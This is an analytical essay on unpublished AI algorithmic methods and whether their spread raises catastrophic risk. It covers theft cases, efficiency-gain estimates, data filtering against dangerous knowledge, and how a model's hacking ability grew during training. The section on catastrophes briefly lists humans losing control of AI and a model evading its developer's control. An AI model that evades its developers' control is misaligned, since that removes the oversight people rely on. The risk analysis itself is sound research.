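# Algorithmic secrets whose spread bears on catastrophic risk

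## What algorithmic secrets are and how they could bear on catastrophe

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished techniques and design know-how that make AI systems cheaper, more capable or easier to run. The leading AI companies hold many of them and keep them secret mostly for commercial reasons, since a method that halves the cost of training is worth a great deal to a firm whose rivals lack it. A few may also bear on catastrophic risk, because their spread could enable more people to build or use a model capable of mass harm. Whether secrecy can prevent that depends largely on how developers make models.

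### From chips and data to a working model

Developers make an AI model from compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the calculation that specialised chips do to train or run the model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Data is the text, images and other material from which the model learns. Algorithms are the methods for structuring the model, training it and running it afterwards. These inputs can partly substitute for one another. A developer with a better method needs fewer chips to reach the same result, so algorithms matter to anyone who hopes to limit dangerous AI by controlling chips.

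Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight, and training adjusts these numbers to improve the outputs. The file of final numbers, the model weights, is for practical purposes the model. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, puts the file for a leading model at several terabytes. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. Some developers publish the file, so anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called an open-weight model. Others keep the file private and sell access to the model over the internet.

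Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text and other material so that it learns the patterns in them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with more than 100 contributors, describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no particular tendency to be useful.

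Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers show it examples of good answers, or they use reinforcement learning (RL), in which they let it attempt tasks and adjust it towards the attempts that score well. Bengio and colleagues rate this stage as needing moderate compute and a lot of labour.

Inference is the use of the finished model to respond to requests. Developers can use extra compute here as well, typically by having the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. They can also add software, known as scaffolding, that gives the model a memory, a web browser or other tools and lets it work through a long task as an agent.

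For years the largest gains in AI capability came from bigger pre-training runs. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. Developing a leading system from scratch still costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But some of the know-how for these later stages costs very little to apply, and a shortage of chips does little to hinder someone who has it.

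### What counts as an algorithmic secret

The most systematic treatment of the subject is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study of how companies could protect algorithmic secrets, published in July 2026 by the research organisation RAND. It uses the term "algorithmic insights" for new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. The term covers both ideas and the code that implements them. It excludes compute, model weights, raw datasets and textbook knowledge, though a new method of cleaning a dataset does count. An insight is a secret as long as its holder keeps it unpublished.

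RAND's three categories correspond to stages in a model's life. Training-time insights change what developers train or how they train it. A familiar example is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Its central mechanism, attention, lets the network identify which parts of a text are relevant to which others, and the design lets the calculation be split efficiently across many chips. Nearly all leading language models use a version of it.

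Post-training insights are ways to improve a base model after the expensive pretraining run. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI used RLHF to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper to run or better at its work. Chain-of-thought prompting is an example. Researchers found in 2022 that language models solved more reasoning problems when the prompt led them to write out their steps, and that for some models, adding "let's think step by step" to the prompt was enough.

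All of these methods are now public. They serve as examples because each could have been kept secret, and because the methods companies currently withhold are hard to list. The categories also overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues themselves place chain-of-thought prompting and scaffolding under both post-training and inference, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, stronger one) under both training and inference. The resources needed to apply a method are often more informative about risk than its category, and they vary widely within each category.

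Secrets vary just as much in size. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and a thief would need time and access to copy it. Toner told the Senate that many other secrets amount to a few sentences or even one, which an intruder could take from an internal document or a chat channel. A secret's size doesn't reliably indicate its value. Experts at a RAND workshop in May 2025 pointed out that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

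Algorithmic secrets have been stolen at least once. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology, which Toner classes as algorithmic secrets. Two other thefts in the same testimony show what the term excludes. Linwei Ding, whom a US court convicted in January 2026 of stealing confidential information from Google, took mainly material on the company's AI chips. A few months after the conviction, hackers broke into Mercor, a supplier of training data, and took four terabytes of data. Both thefts could help a competitor, but chip designs and datasets are different assets from algorithmic secrets, and the obstacles to using them are different.

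### How a secret differs from a model's weights

Algorithmic secrets differ from model weights, which have been the main focus of public discussion of AI security. Someone who steals a weights file and has the hardware to run it can use the model at once and fine-tune it for their own purposes, without doing any research. But they have only that one model, which will become outdated as better ones are developed.

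Someone who steals a method for making models can apply it to every model they train from then on, although the method alone gives them no model to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use RLHF as an example. An adversary that had obtained the core technique before its publication could have made all its later language models far more usable. For this reason, they judge certain insights to be, in some respects, more strategically valuable than any single model.

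An actor can use a whole training recipe only if it has the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. An actor without them can still sell the recipe to somebody better equipped, or use part of it to fill a particular gap.

This contrast is sharpest for secrets about training and weaker for other secrets. Someone who learns a new way to prompt a model or connect it to tools may need only an open-weight model and some rented hardware to use it, and can benefit almost as quickly as someone who steals a model's weights. Weights and secrets also overlap a little, since access to the weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

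### Which catastrophes are in question

"Catastrophe" here covers an attack with a mass-casualty weapon that a model helped someone make, a large-scale cyberattack, humans losing control of an AI system, and a person or group using AI to seize power.

Much of this has a counterpart in law. In the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), which regulates developers of the most compute-intensive models, legislators defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must take one of three forms:

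- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute's definition is too narrow for this report in two ways. If a criminal gang closely directed a model through an attack on a hospital network, the cyberattack clause would seem not to apply, because humans were supervising. This report counts such an attack if it is large enough. The statute also leaves out the seizure of power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes it in the form of a stable authoritarian regime that locks in harmful conditions. A secret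 that leaks could strengthen an authoritarian state, and one that never leaks could help to leave a single company or government far ahead of everyone else. The agenda also lists war between great powers, which secrets would affect less directly, by shifting the balance between rivals.

The harms range from California's threshold of 50 casualties to human extinction, which Barnett and Scher regard as the default result if developers soon build AI that far surpasses humans. Someone worried mainly about the largest harms will give up much more to keep a method secret than someone worried mainly about the smallest.

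In each of these cases, the secret changes who can train or run a capable model, or how much an existing model can do. Damage follows only if someone then misuses the model or fails to control it. California's law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but legislators wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. A method that sharply lowers the compute needed for a given capability is one way this could happen.

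### Who might receive a secret

The same secret can be very useful to one recipient and useless to another, so it helps to distinguish three kinds of recipient.

A rival state or large lab already has chips, data and skilled staff on roughly the leaders' scale. A secret could let it close a remaining gap or get more from each training run, which would change who leads and by how much.

A compute-poor state or firm can afford only a small fraction of what the leaders spend on compute. Published methods are making training cheaper for everyone, but an efficiency secret could let such a state or firm afford to train a capability years earlier than it otherwise would. "Compute-poor" is a relative term, since the Chinese company DeepSeek was short of compute relative to its American competitors and almost nobody else. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million of compute for the final training run of its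 V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments, while analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

A small group, such as a terrorist cell, a criminal gang or one person with some technical skill, cannot train a leading model and has to start from one that others have built. A secret about elicitation could help such a group draw more capability out of an existing model through prompting, tools, extra computation or light fine-tuning. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that post-training and inference insights may deserve particular attention for this reason. The group could also benefit from an efficiency secret without learning it, if a better-equipped developer used the method and then published the model's weights.

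Which recipients matter most depends on the catastrophe. Losing control of a very capable system requires someone who can build or run one, so the two larger kinds of recipient matter most for that risk. They also matter most for seizing power. Small groups matter mainly for weapons and cyberattacks, where a moderately capable model may be enough for someone who intends harm.

### Two claims about secrecy

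The argument for guarding algorithmic secrets is that protection slows proliferation. In *lock down the labs*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that American investment in AI counts for nothing if China can steal either the weights or the key technical breakthroughs. Barnett and Scher instead want the world to be able to halt frontier development, and they fear that others could use the secrets to train powerful models with fewer resources. They argue that governments and developers may therefore need to restrict publication of the riskiest methods, and they suspect that protecting secrets is more neglected than protecting weights.

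The opposing claim is that know-how spreads regardless of security. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage describes the difficulties, though he doesn't think security is hopeless. People move between companies all the time and take secrets with them, and a company can hardly stop others from distilling its model without making the product less useful. Toner also notes that secrets often spread when researchers change employers, and adds that Chinese AI scientists are innovative. If so, some of them will find the same methods on their own, which no security measure can prevent.

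The two claims are less opposed than they sound. A method that leaks after two years has still been secret for that time, and protection that barely delays a large lab might delay a small group for much longer. The questions to settle are how long protection delays the spread of a given method, whom it delays, and whether anyone can make good use of the time.

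## How to tell which secrets matter for safety and not only for commerce

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was worried about Chinese industrial espionage, thought that people trying to steal the secrets might be succeeding, and wanted the US government to help companies defend themselves. But $100 million is a commercial valuation. A method can be worth that much because it makes a chatbot cheaper to run, and someone planning an attack might have no use for it.

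### Properties that affect theft

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe secrets by six properties. Four affect how easily a secret gets out:

- Size is the amount of information a thief has to carry off.
- Access is the number of people who need the secret to do their jobs.
- Medium is where the secret exists, which could be source code, design documents, slides for executives or a researcher's memory.
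- Observability is how much outsiders can infer from the product's behaviour or other public signals.

The remaining two affect how much a thief gains. Transferability is how well the method carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long the method stays valuable, which depends on how soon a better one replaces it or somebody else discovers it. Some innovations give an advantage for a few weeks, others possibly for years.

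RAND found no strong correlation between a secret's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, and Amodei's example of a few lines of code fits that finding. So a company can't count on protecting just a few obvious assets. A training recipe may also exist as code, in internal documents and in its developers' heads, and a thief needs only one of these.

None of the six properties measures harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to say which secrets companies should guard, because they think the decision depends on matters outside a security study. These include whether the secret could enable harmful capabilities, how likely others are to discover it, the state of competition, and how fast and in what direction AI ought to develop. They also don't estimate the damage from any particular theft. For methods that improve AI generally, they call the choice between sharing and control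 highly contested and say the answer might change as new capabilities emerge.

A guide to security can reasonably leave open which secrets to protect, since the same security measures work for any of them. Companies and governments still have to decide which ones to protect, and that is the harder part of the problem.

### Five questions to ask about a secret

Much of what RAND sets aside comes down to five questions:

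1. Does the secret lower a barrier that now keeps someone out, and whom does that barrier keep out?
2. Does it raise dangerous abilities in particular, or all abilities together?
3. What else must the recipient have in order to use it?
4. How long would others take to find it for themselves?
5. Can outsiders infer it from the product?

Questions 1 to 3 indicate how much harm the secret could do if it spread, and the other two indicate whether guarding it would achieve anything. A dangerous method that every competent lab will work out within a month is a poor candidate for expensive protection, and so is a well-hidden method that helps nobody do harm.

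The barrier in question 1 is often compute. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) explains that much AI policy depends on this barrier, because when capable models need enormous data centres, only a few companies can build them and regulators can find those companies. A method that gets the same ability from a much smaller model weakens such policy.

Expertise is another barrier. Amodei described a future model that could let an unskilled person do things that now take a PhD in virology. He guessed that this would raise the number of people able to do something so destructive from tens of thousands to tens of millions. The figures were offhand, but they illustrate why a secret that helps novices may matter more than one that helps specialists. Question 1 includes the word "now" because a secret can't remove a barrier that published methods and open-weight models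 have already removed.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast a technique that improves medical reasoning with one that makes it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction. Both are specific to a domain, and it is fairly clear which one should spread. General improvements are harder to judge, because their spread usually costs the originator money while its effect on everyone else is disputed.

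Questions 4 and 5 are connected, because competitors who see that something works know where to look. RAND's example of an easily noticed insight is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Amodei credited OpenAI with the first of these innovations and said that Anthropic had since made others, all within about six months. A subtle training trick, by contrast, may not be visible in the finished model.

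### The questions applied to five methods

A kernel is a small program that tells a chip how to carry out one operation. Companies write fast kernels for serving, which means running a finished model for its users. FlashAttention, a published example, rearranges the attention calculation so that the chip moves less data in and out of memory. A secret kernel that cut serving costs by a third could be very valuable to a company with hundreds of millions of users. But the kernel is useless without a model to run, and a small group that rents hardware would save only a third of a modest bill. There are also good public substitutes. The Decoder reported that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, gave away its high-performance attention kernels along with the weights of its Kimi K3 model. So a secret kernel matters only for commerce in nearly all circumstances. It would matter for safety if running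 costs were what stopped attackers, for instance because an attack needed thousands of agents to search for software flaws for weeks.

Compute-optimal scaling rules are harder to classify. They specify how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more data. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, so with fixed compute, doubling the number of weights halves the amount of text the model can be trained on. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published the best-known rule, which is named after their Chinchilla model. It moved developers towards smaller models and more data.

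A rule for balancing model size against training data improves all of a model's abilities together and helps only those who train models from scratch. A rival lab or a state with little computing power could use it, but a terrorist cell would gain nothing directly. Secrecy also looks weak, because a developer can find the rule by training many small models and fitting a curve to the results. Amodei recalled measuring scaling trends when models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, amounts he likened to an academic grant. Anyone who learns a leading model's size and the amount of its training data can also work out roughly which rule its developer followed.

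There is a much stronger case for protecting a recipe for training long-horizon agents, which are models that pursue a goal through many steps over hours or days. Developers train such agents largely by reinforcement learning on simulated tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes how the company started from its existing Kimi K3 and applied far more post-training compute, with tasks from hundreds of domains. To do this, it reworked its reinforcement-learning software, the isolated computers in which the model practises, the scheduling of attempts and the checks on task quality.

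Anyone who obtained a recipe for training agents to work unattended for hours would still need chips and good engineers, but they could start from an open-weight model instead of paying for pre-training. Many states and firms that could not build a leading model from scratch could therefore use the recipe. The method is general, but an agent that pursues a goal without supervision would also be useful for a large cyberattack, and it is harder to control. Outsiders can see that a product works unattended for hours without learning how its developer achieved this. The recipe's size also makes it harder to steal, though a rival might need to steal only the two or three ideas it had missed.

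The likely recipients of a scaffold that raises cyber performance are much smaller groups, since a criminal gang could add it to an open-weight model the day they got it. The scaffold directly improves a dangerous ability, and the gang would need no training run and little expertise to use it. Such a secret may not last long, because many security firms are looking for the same tricks and a product built on the scaffold may reveal some of its workings to users.

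Defenders could also use it to find flaws in their own software before an attacker does. China's draft export rules of October 2026 make a similar distinction between cyber tools. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the rules would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware but only restrict tools that help find vulnerabilities. The draft suggests that a government can sort methods by domain when a method clearly has one.

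### A method whose spread may reduce risk

An unpublished method for filtering dangerous material out of training data is also an algorithmic secret, but it reverses the answer to question 1 because it raises a barrier.

Filtering dangerous text out of pre-training data is most useful for open-weight models, since users can fine-tune away safeguards added at the end of training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered out text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion weights each. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. On test questions that stand in for truly dangerous ones, it prevented the models from acquiring the targeted knowledge about as well as existing post-training safeguards did.

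In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered data and also interleaved steps that pushed the models away from predicting the unwanted material correctly. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute, then tried to put it back, as an adversary would, by fine-tuning the models on medical text. A model with a billion weights needed more than 20 times as much of this text to match an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. The largest open-weight models have thousands of times as many weights, and it is unclear whether the advantage holds at that size. Someone who already has the dangerous documents can also give them to a filtered model while using it.

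Even so, the case for publishing such methods is strong, and both research teams did publish. An attacker gains little from knowing how a filter works. The important recipients are other developers, especially those who release weights and would not pay to invent a filter themselves. A company that kept every training method secret by default would withhold this one too. The list of documents that the filter removed may still deserve protection, because in some fields it would be a good reading guide for an attacker.

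### Whether dangerous ability can be separated from general ability

Filtering helps only if a developer can remove a dangerous ability and keep the rest, and Question 2 depends on this too. If dangerous abilities always improved along with general ones, every general improvement would be partly dangerous.

In October 2026 Moonshot published an unusually direct test. While extending the post-training of Kimi K3 to make K3.1 Pro, the company found that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Moonshot traced the improvement to security tasks among the reinforcement-learning exercises and to security-related text in the data for mid-training, which comes between the broad first phase of training and post-training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, which seems too generous given that the exercises included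 security tasks.

Moonshot removed the security material from both stages for the open-weight release and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested this version on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the software's usual defences on.

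A version trained with the security material left in solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model, trained without it, solved 81%. The original K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing the material therefore reduced a gain of about 57 percentage points by less than 10, leaving roughly five-sixths of the improvement. The removal also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which might frustrate an attacker who needed one particular exploit but would hardly hinder one who could choose among many targets.

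The result probably means that hacking is mostly good programming plus persistence, and that a developer who trains for those will get a capable hacker. But K3.1 Pro starts from K3, whose pre-training data presumably included a great deal about security, so Moonshot tested only whether late filtering can hold back an ability whose foundations are already there. Filtering from the start, as in *Deep Ignorance* and in Glarou and Jaggi, ought to work better, though neither study tested hacking.

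However, K3 itself offers some evidence that a model can look strong in general and be much weaker at hacking. In July 2026 it scored close to the leading American models on popular general benchmarks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American government testing institutes, then measured how far models got towards a working exploit for 41 vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Leading American models averaged 76.2%, and K3 trailed them by a wide margin, as The Decoder reported. But K3 also lagged in mathematics, so its benchmark scores may have overstated its general ability. Either way, about three months of further work took the model from 33.3% to 81% on Moonshot's own test, even with the security material removed.

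How well dangerous capabilities can be separated from commercially useful ones probably depends on the domain. Making a pathogen more dangerous requires particular facts, and a model that lacks them can still write good software. Hacking draws on skills that every developer of coding agents is trying to improve, so it is much harder to reduce a model's hacking ability without making the product worse. A secret method for building better coding agents therefore also improves hacking, even if its inventors did not intend it to.

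Developers may also find out too late what a method can do. Amodei said that a developer doesn't truly know what a model can do until a million people are using it. Moonshot identified the sources of its model's hacking skill only after the skill had appeared. A company that sorts its methods by their intended purpose will therefore misclassify some of them. For general methods, it would do better to consider which recipients the method would help gain dangerous capabilities and what else they would need.

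Moonshot's standard for release was a version of question 1. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By that reasoning, the release gave attackers little they could not already get. However, the operator of a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off a user, and nobody can do that once the weights are on someone else's machine. Similarly, a leaked method that only reproduces what a commercial product already does still helps anyone whom the product's operator would have stopped.

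## How efficiency gains lower the compute a dangerous model needs

The cost of the largest training runs limits who can build a dangerous model from scratch, but better methods keep lowering the compute that a given capability needs. If that amount halves every year, a state with a hundredth of the leaders' compute has to wait almost seven years to match what they can do today, compared with two years if it falls tenfold every year. Estimates of the rate range from about 10% to several hundredfold a year.

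### How researchers measure an efficiency gain

The basic quantity is the compute-efficiency gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the training compute needed for a given capability. If an old method needs 10^25 FLOP to reach some test score and a new one needs 2.5 × 10^24, the gain is 4. Effective compute combines this gain with the compute that a developer actually spends:

effective compute = compute-efficiency gain × training compute

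If a new training method needs only a quarter of the compute that the old one did, a developer who uses 10^25 FLOP with the new method has 4 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. The resulting model should be roughly the same as one trained by the old method with four times as much compute.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) was an early measurement of efficiency gains in image recognition. They found that by 2019, training a model to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute than training AlexNet had.

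Language models are harder to compare, because retraining old ones at full size costs too much. Researchers instead fit an equation to published results. They start from a scaling law, which relates a model's loss to its size and its training data. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token of text it has not seen, so lower is better. The version in the 2022 Chinchilla work is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

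L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite model, and B/D^β is the loss added by having finite data. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to the results. With the Chinchilla value of α, 0.34, doubling the number of weights cuts A/N^α by about a fifth.

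Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, added time to this equation. They assumed that better methods make a model perform as though it had more weights and more data than it really has, and that this bonus grows exponentially:

N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y0))

Y is the model's year of publication, Y0 is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the growth rates. Both rates are estimated by replacing N and D with N_eff and D_eff in the scaling law and fitting it to models from different years. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. For example, if effective weights and effective data each double every 18 months, effective compute doubles every nine months.

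### Estimates of the yearly rate

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their equation on some 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's scores on standard collections of text. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 each year, which most people round to 3.

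Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a gain of roughly 22,000×. Ho and colleagues warned that they never observed a gain that large in their data. They also saw no compelling evidence that modern methods can train an extremely small model to match a far larger one. This caveat matters because the fear about proliferation is that somebody will train such a model.

A similar figure comes from the cost of running models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering fell 5× to 10× a year. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked only at open-weight models, which sell at thin margins because anyone can host them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about 3× a year.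 But a method can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train, so this result supports the training figure less than their agreement suggests.

The highest estimates come from a more direct method. Researchers choose a test score, find the first model to reach it, and then find each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line fitted through these models gives the yearly rate of efficiency gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this method to check a statistical estimate of about 6× a year. The results ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of around 10×, and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable.

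Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agenda on avoiding extinction, applied the same method in December 2025 to models from 2023 to 2025. Their scores also reflect post-training. The median slope was 16× a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60×. His overall guess was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Anson Ho reviewed these estimates in 2026 for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. His best guess is that efficiency improves 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This is his own view, not Epoch's, and he says the numbers could easily change. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) later pooled four estimates and arrived at about 2.5× a year, but it gave most weight to the cost of running models.

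The evidence supports a severalfold fall each year in the training compute needed to reach a given test score, but not a much more precise estimate.

### Why the estimates disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that someone has already reached. Frontier progress is the increase in what the leaders can do with a given amount of compute as methods improve. The two can differ a great deal because a follower knows that the capability is possible, has often heard roughly how the leader achieved it, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs.

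Such distillation can produce very large apparent gains. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation also does little for the leading developer, because it needs a stronger model to copy. A distilled model is therefore good evidence of how much compute it takes to copy a capability, but poor evidence of how much it takes to reach that capability first.

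Catch-up is usually the more relevant rate for proliferation. Once a leading company trains a model that could help make a weapon, proliferation depends on how soon others can afford to train an equally capable one. But catch-up estimates describe followers who can use whatever help is available, including other models' outputs. An actor without that help would progress more slowly.

The estimates also differ in which stages of training they cover. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate excludes post-training. The later review cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of about 10× in training compute on some tests. Part of that saving only shifts compute from training to use, since reasoning models need more of it to run. Somebody who wants a few dozen answers about a pathogen will hardly notice the extra compute, but it will matter to somebody who wants thousands of agents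 searching for software flaws.

Training aimed at benchmarks also pushes the estimates up. Developers work hard to score well on popular tests, so a newer model may match an older one's score without matching it on other tasks. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical, because models generalise to some extent. The error could be larger for dangerous capabilities, since few developers deliberately train for them. But Moonshot's experience with K3.1 Pro shows that hacking ability can rise quickly even when it isn't the aim.

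Data is also scarce. Companies seldom disclose how much compute they used, so a trend line may rest on a handful of models, and one inefficient model can distort it. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. The gap reflects how much compute xAI used to train Grok 4. Extrapolating from it to a full year would give an implausible efficiency gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million times.

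Statistical models avoid this problem but have others. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that Ho and colleagues treated all developers in a given year as having equally good methods. In reality, some have better methods than others, and they decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. A company that is already ahead may choose not to scale up. Its model then does well with modest data, so the fitted equation underestimates the effect of data and overestimates the effect of the passage of time.

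There is some sign that this happened. Experiments that hold methods fixed put the data exponent β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is divided by β, so to a first approximation it would be about nine times too high. That factor applies to the logarithmic growth rate, so correcting for it would reduce 2.7× a year to roughly 1.12×, or 12% a year.

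Whitfill adds that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The bias can also be in the opposite direction if the developers with the most data also have the best methods. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the method returned 16.5% when data and quality of methods had a moderate positive correlation, and 93% when the correlation was equally strong but negative. Ho, writing about his own paper, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". I don't expect more observational data to settle the question, because the same problem affects nearly every attempt to infer progress from models that companies chose to build.

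### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

Experiments offer a way around this, and they also help with a puzzle Ho raises about his own best guess of a 10× efficiency gain each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a millionfold gain, yet the two networks have a good deal in common.

To find the sources of the efficiency gains, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, swapped the components of a small modern transformer for older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the modern components cut the compute needed by less than 2×. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer itself, cut it by 7.9×, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7×. Even after adding improvements that other researchers had measured,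 they could account for less than 100× of the supposed 22,000× gain.

They then trained models of many sizes to see whether the gains depended on scale. They mainly compared the transformer with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that processes text one token at a time. Ho reports that in an earlier version of the study, the transformer's advantage was 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. In the revised version, the advantage also grew, from 7.9× at a weak level of performance to 29× at a stronger one.

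The gap widens because the transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as training compute, C, grows. Once the irreducible part E is subtracted, the loss is proportional to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the transformer. The transformer's advantage therefore grows roughly as C^0.28, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. An early-style transformer and a modern one improved at almost the same pace, so the refinements since 2017 that the study tested seem to help about equally at every size.

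The Chinchilla rule is another scale-dependent improvement. It replaced a 2020 rule, known as Kaplan scaling, that had led developers to build models too large for their training data. This wasted a small share of the compute in small runs and a larger share in large ones.

When the estimates are extrapolated to a large 2023 training run, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a 352× efficiency gain, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7×, and everything else for 2.6×. The total gain is around 3,360×, and the first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, make up 88% of it in logarithmic terms. At 10^16 FLOP, the same decade of progress might yield only a 20× gain, which is less than hardware improved over the period.

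That is a very long extrapolation from experiments that used less than 10^18 FLOP each, on eight ageing chips. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. The earlier version of the study extrapolated further, to 10^23 FLOP, and got more than 20,000×. The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale within the range they covered, but weak evidence of its size in a modern training run. They also did not include the reinforcement learning that now drives much of the progress.

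If the pattern does hold, large developers gain much more from new methods than small ones do. Suppose a new method makes no difference at 10^24 FLOP, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A capability that used to need 10^26 FLOP would then need 2.5 × 10^25, a fourfold saving for a leading company, but a developer who can afford only 10^24 FLOP would gain nothing.

Such a method is also hard to discover without a lot of compute, because it looks unremarkable in small tests. Competitors therefore may not always be able to rediscover a scaling rule easily by training small models. The Kaplan rule was wrong partly because it was based on small models.

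Scale dependence also makes the historical trend a poor guide to the future. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever-larger modern transformers can appear to gain about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant advantage of about 2× when compared with an ordinary transformer. The apparent growth comes from developers scaling up an old invention, not from new ones. If someone first reaches a dangerous capability with a modern transformer, the compute they use already reflects that old gain, and only further improvements can reduce the compute the capability needs.

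### Better data as a source of gains

Many of those further improvements may come from data. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and used combinations of them to train small models with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while updating the recipe over the same period cut it by a factor of 3.7.

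The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection draws on the whole web, from which a trained classifier selected the pages most likely to improve a model.

The newer recipe and data together improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. This is far less than the 44× their separate gains would give if multiplied. The gains from the transformer components also overlapped. Someone who steals several efficiency secrets should therefore expect a smaller total gain than the product of the individual gains, especially if some of the secrets solve the same problem.

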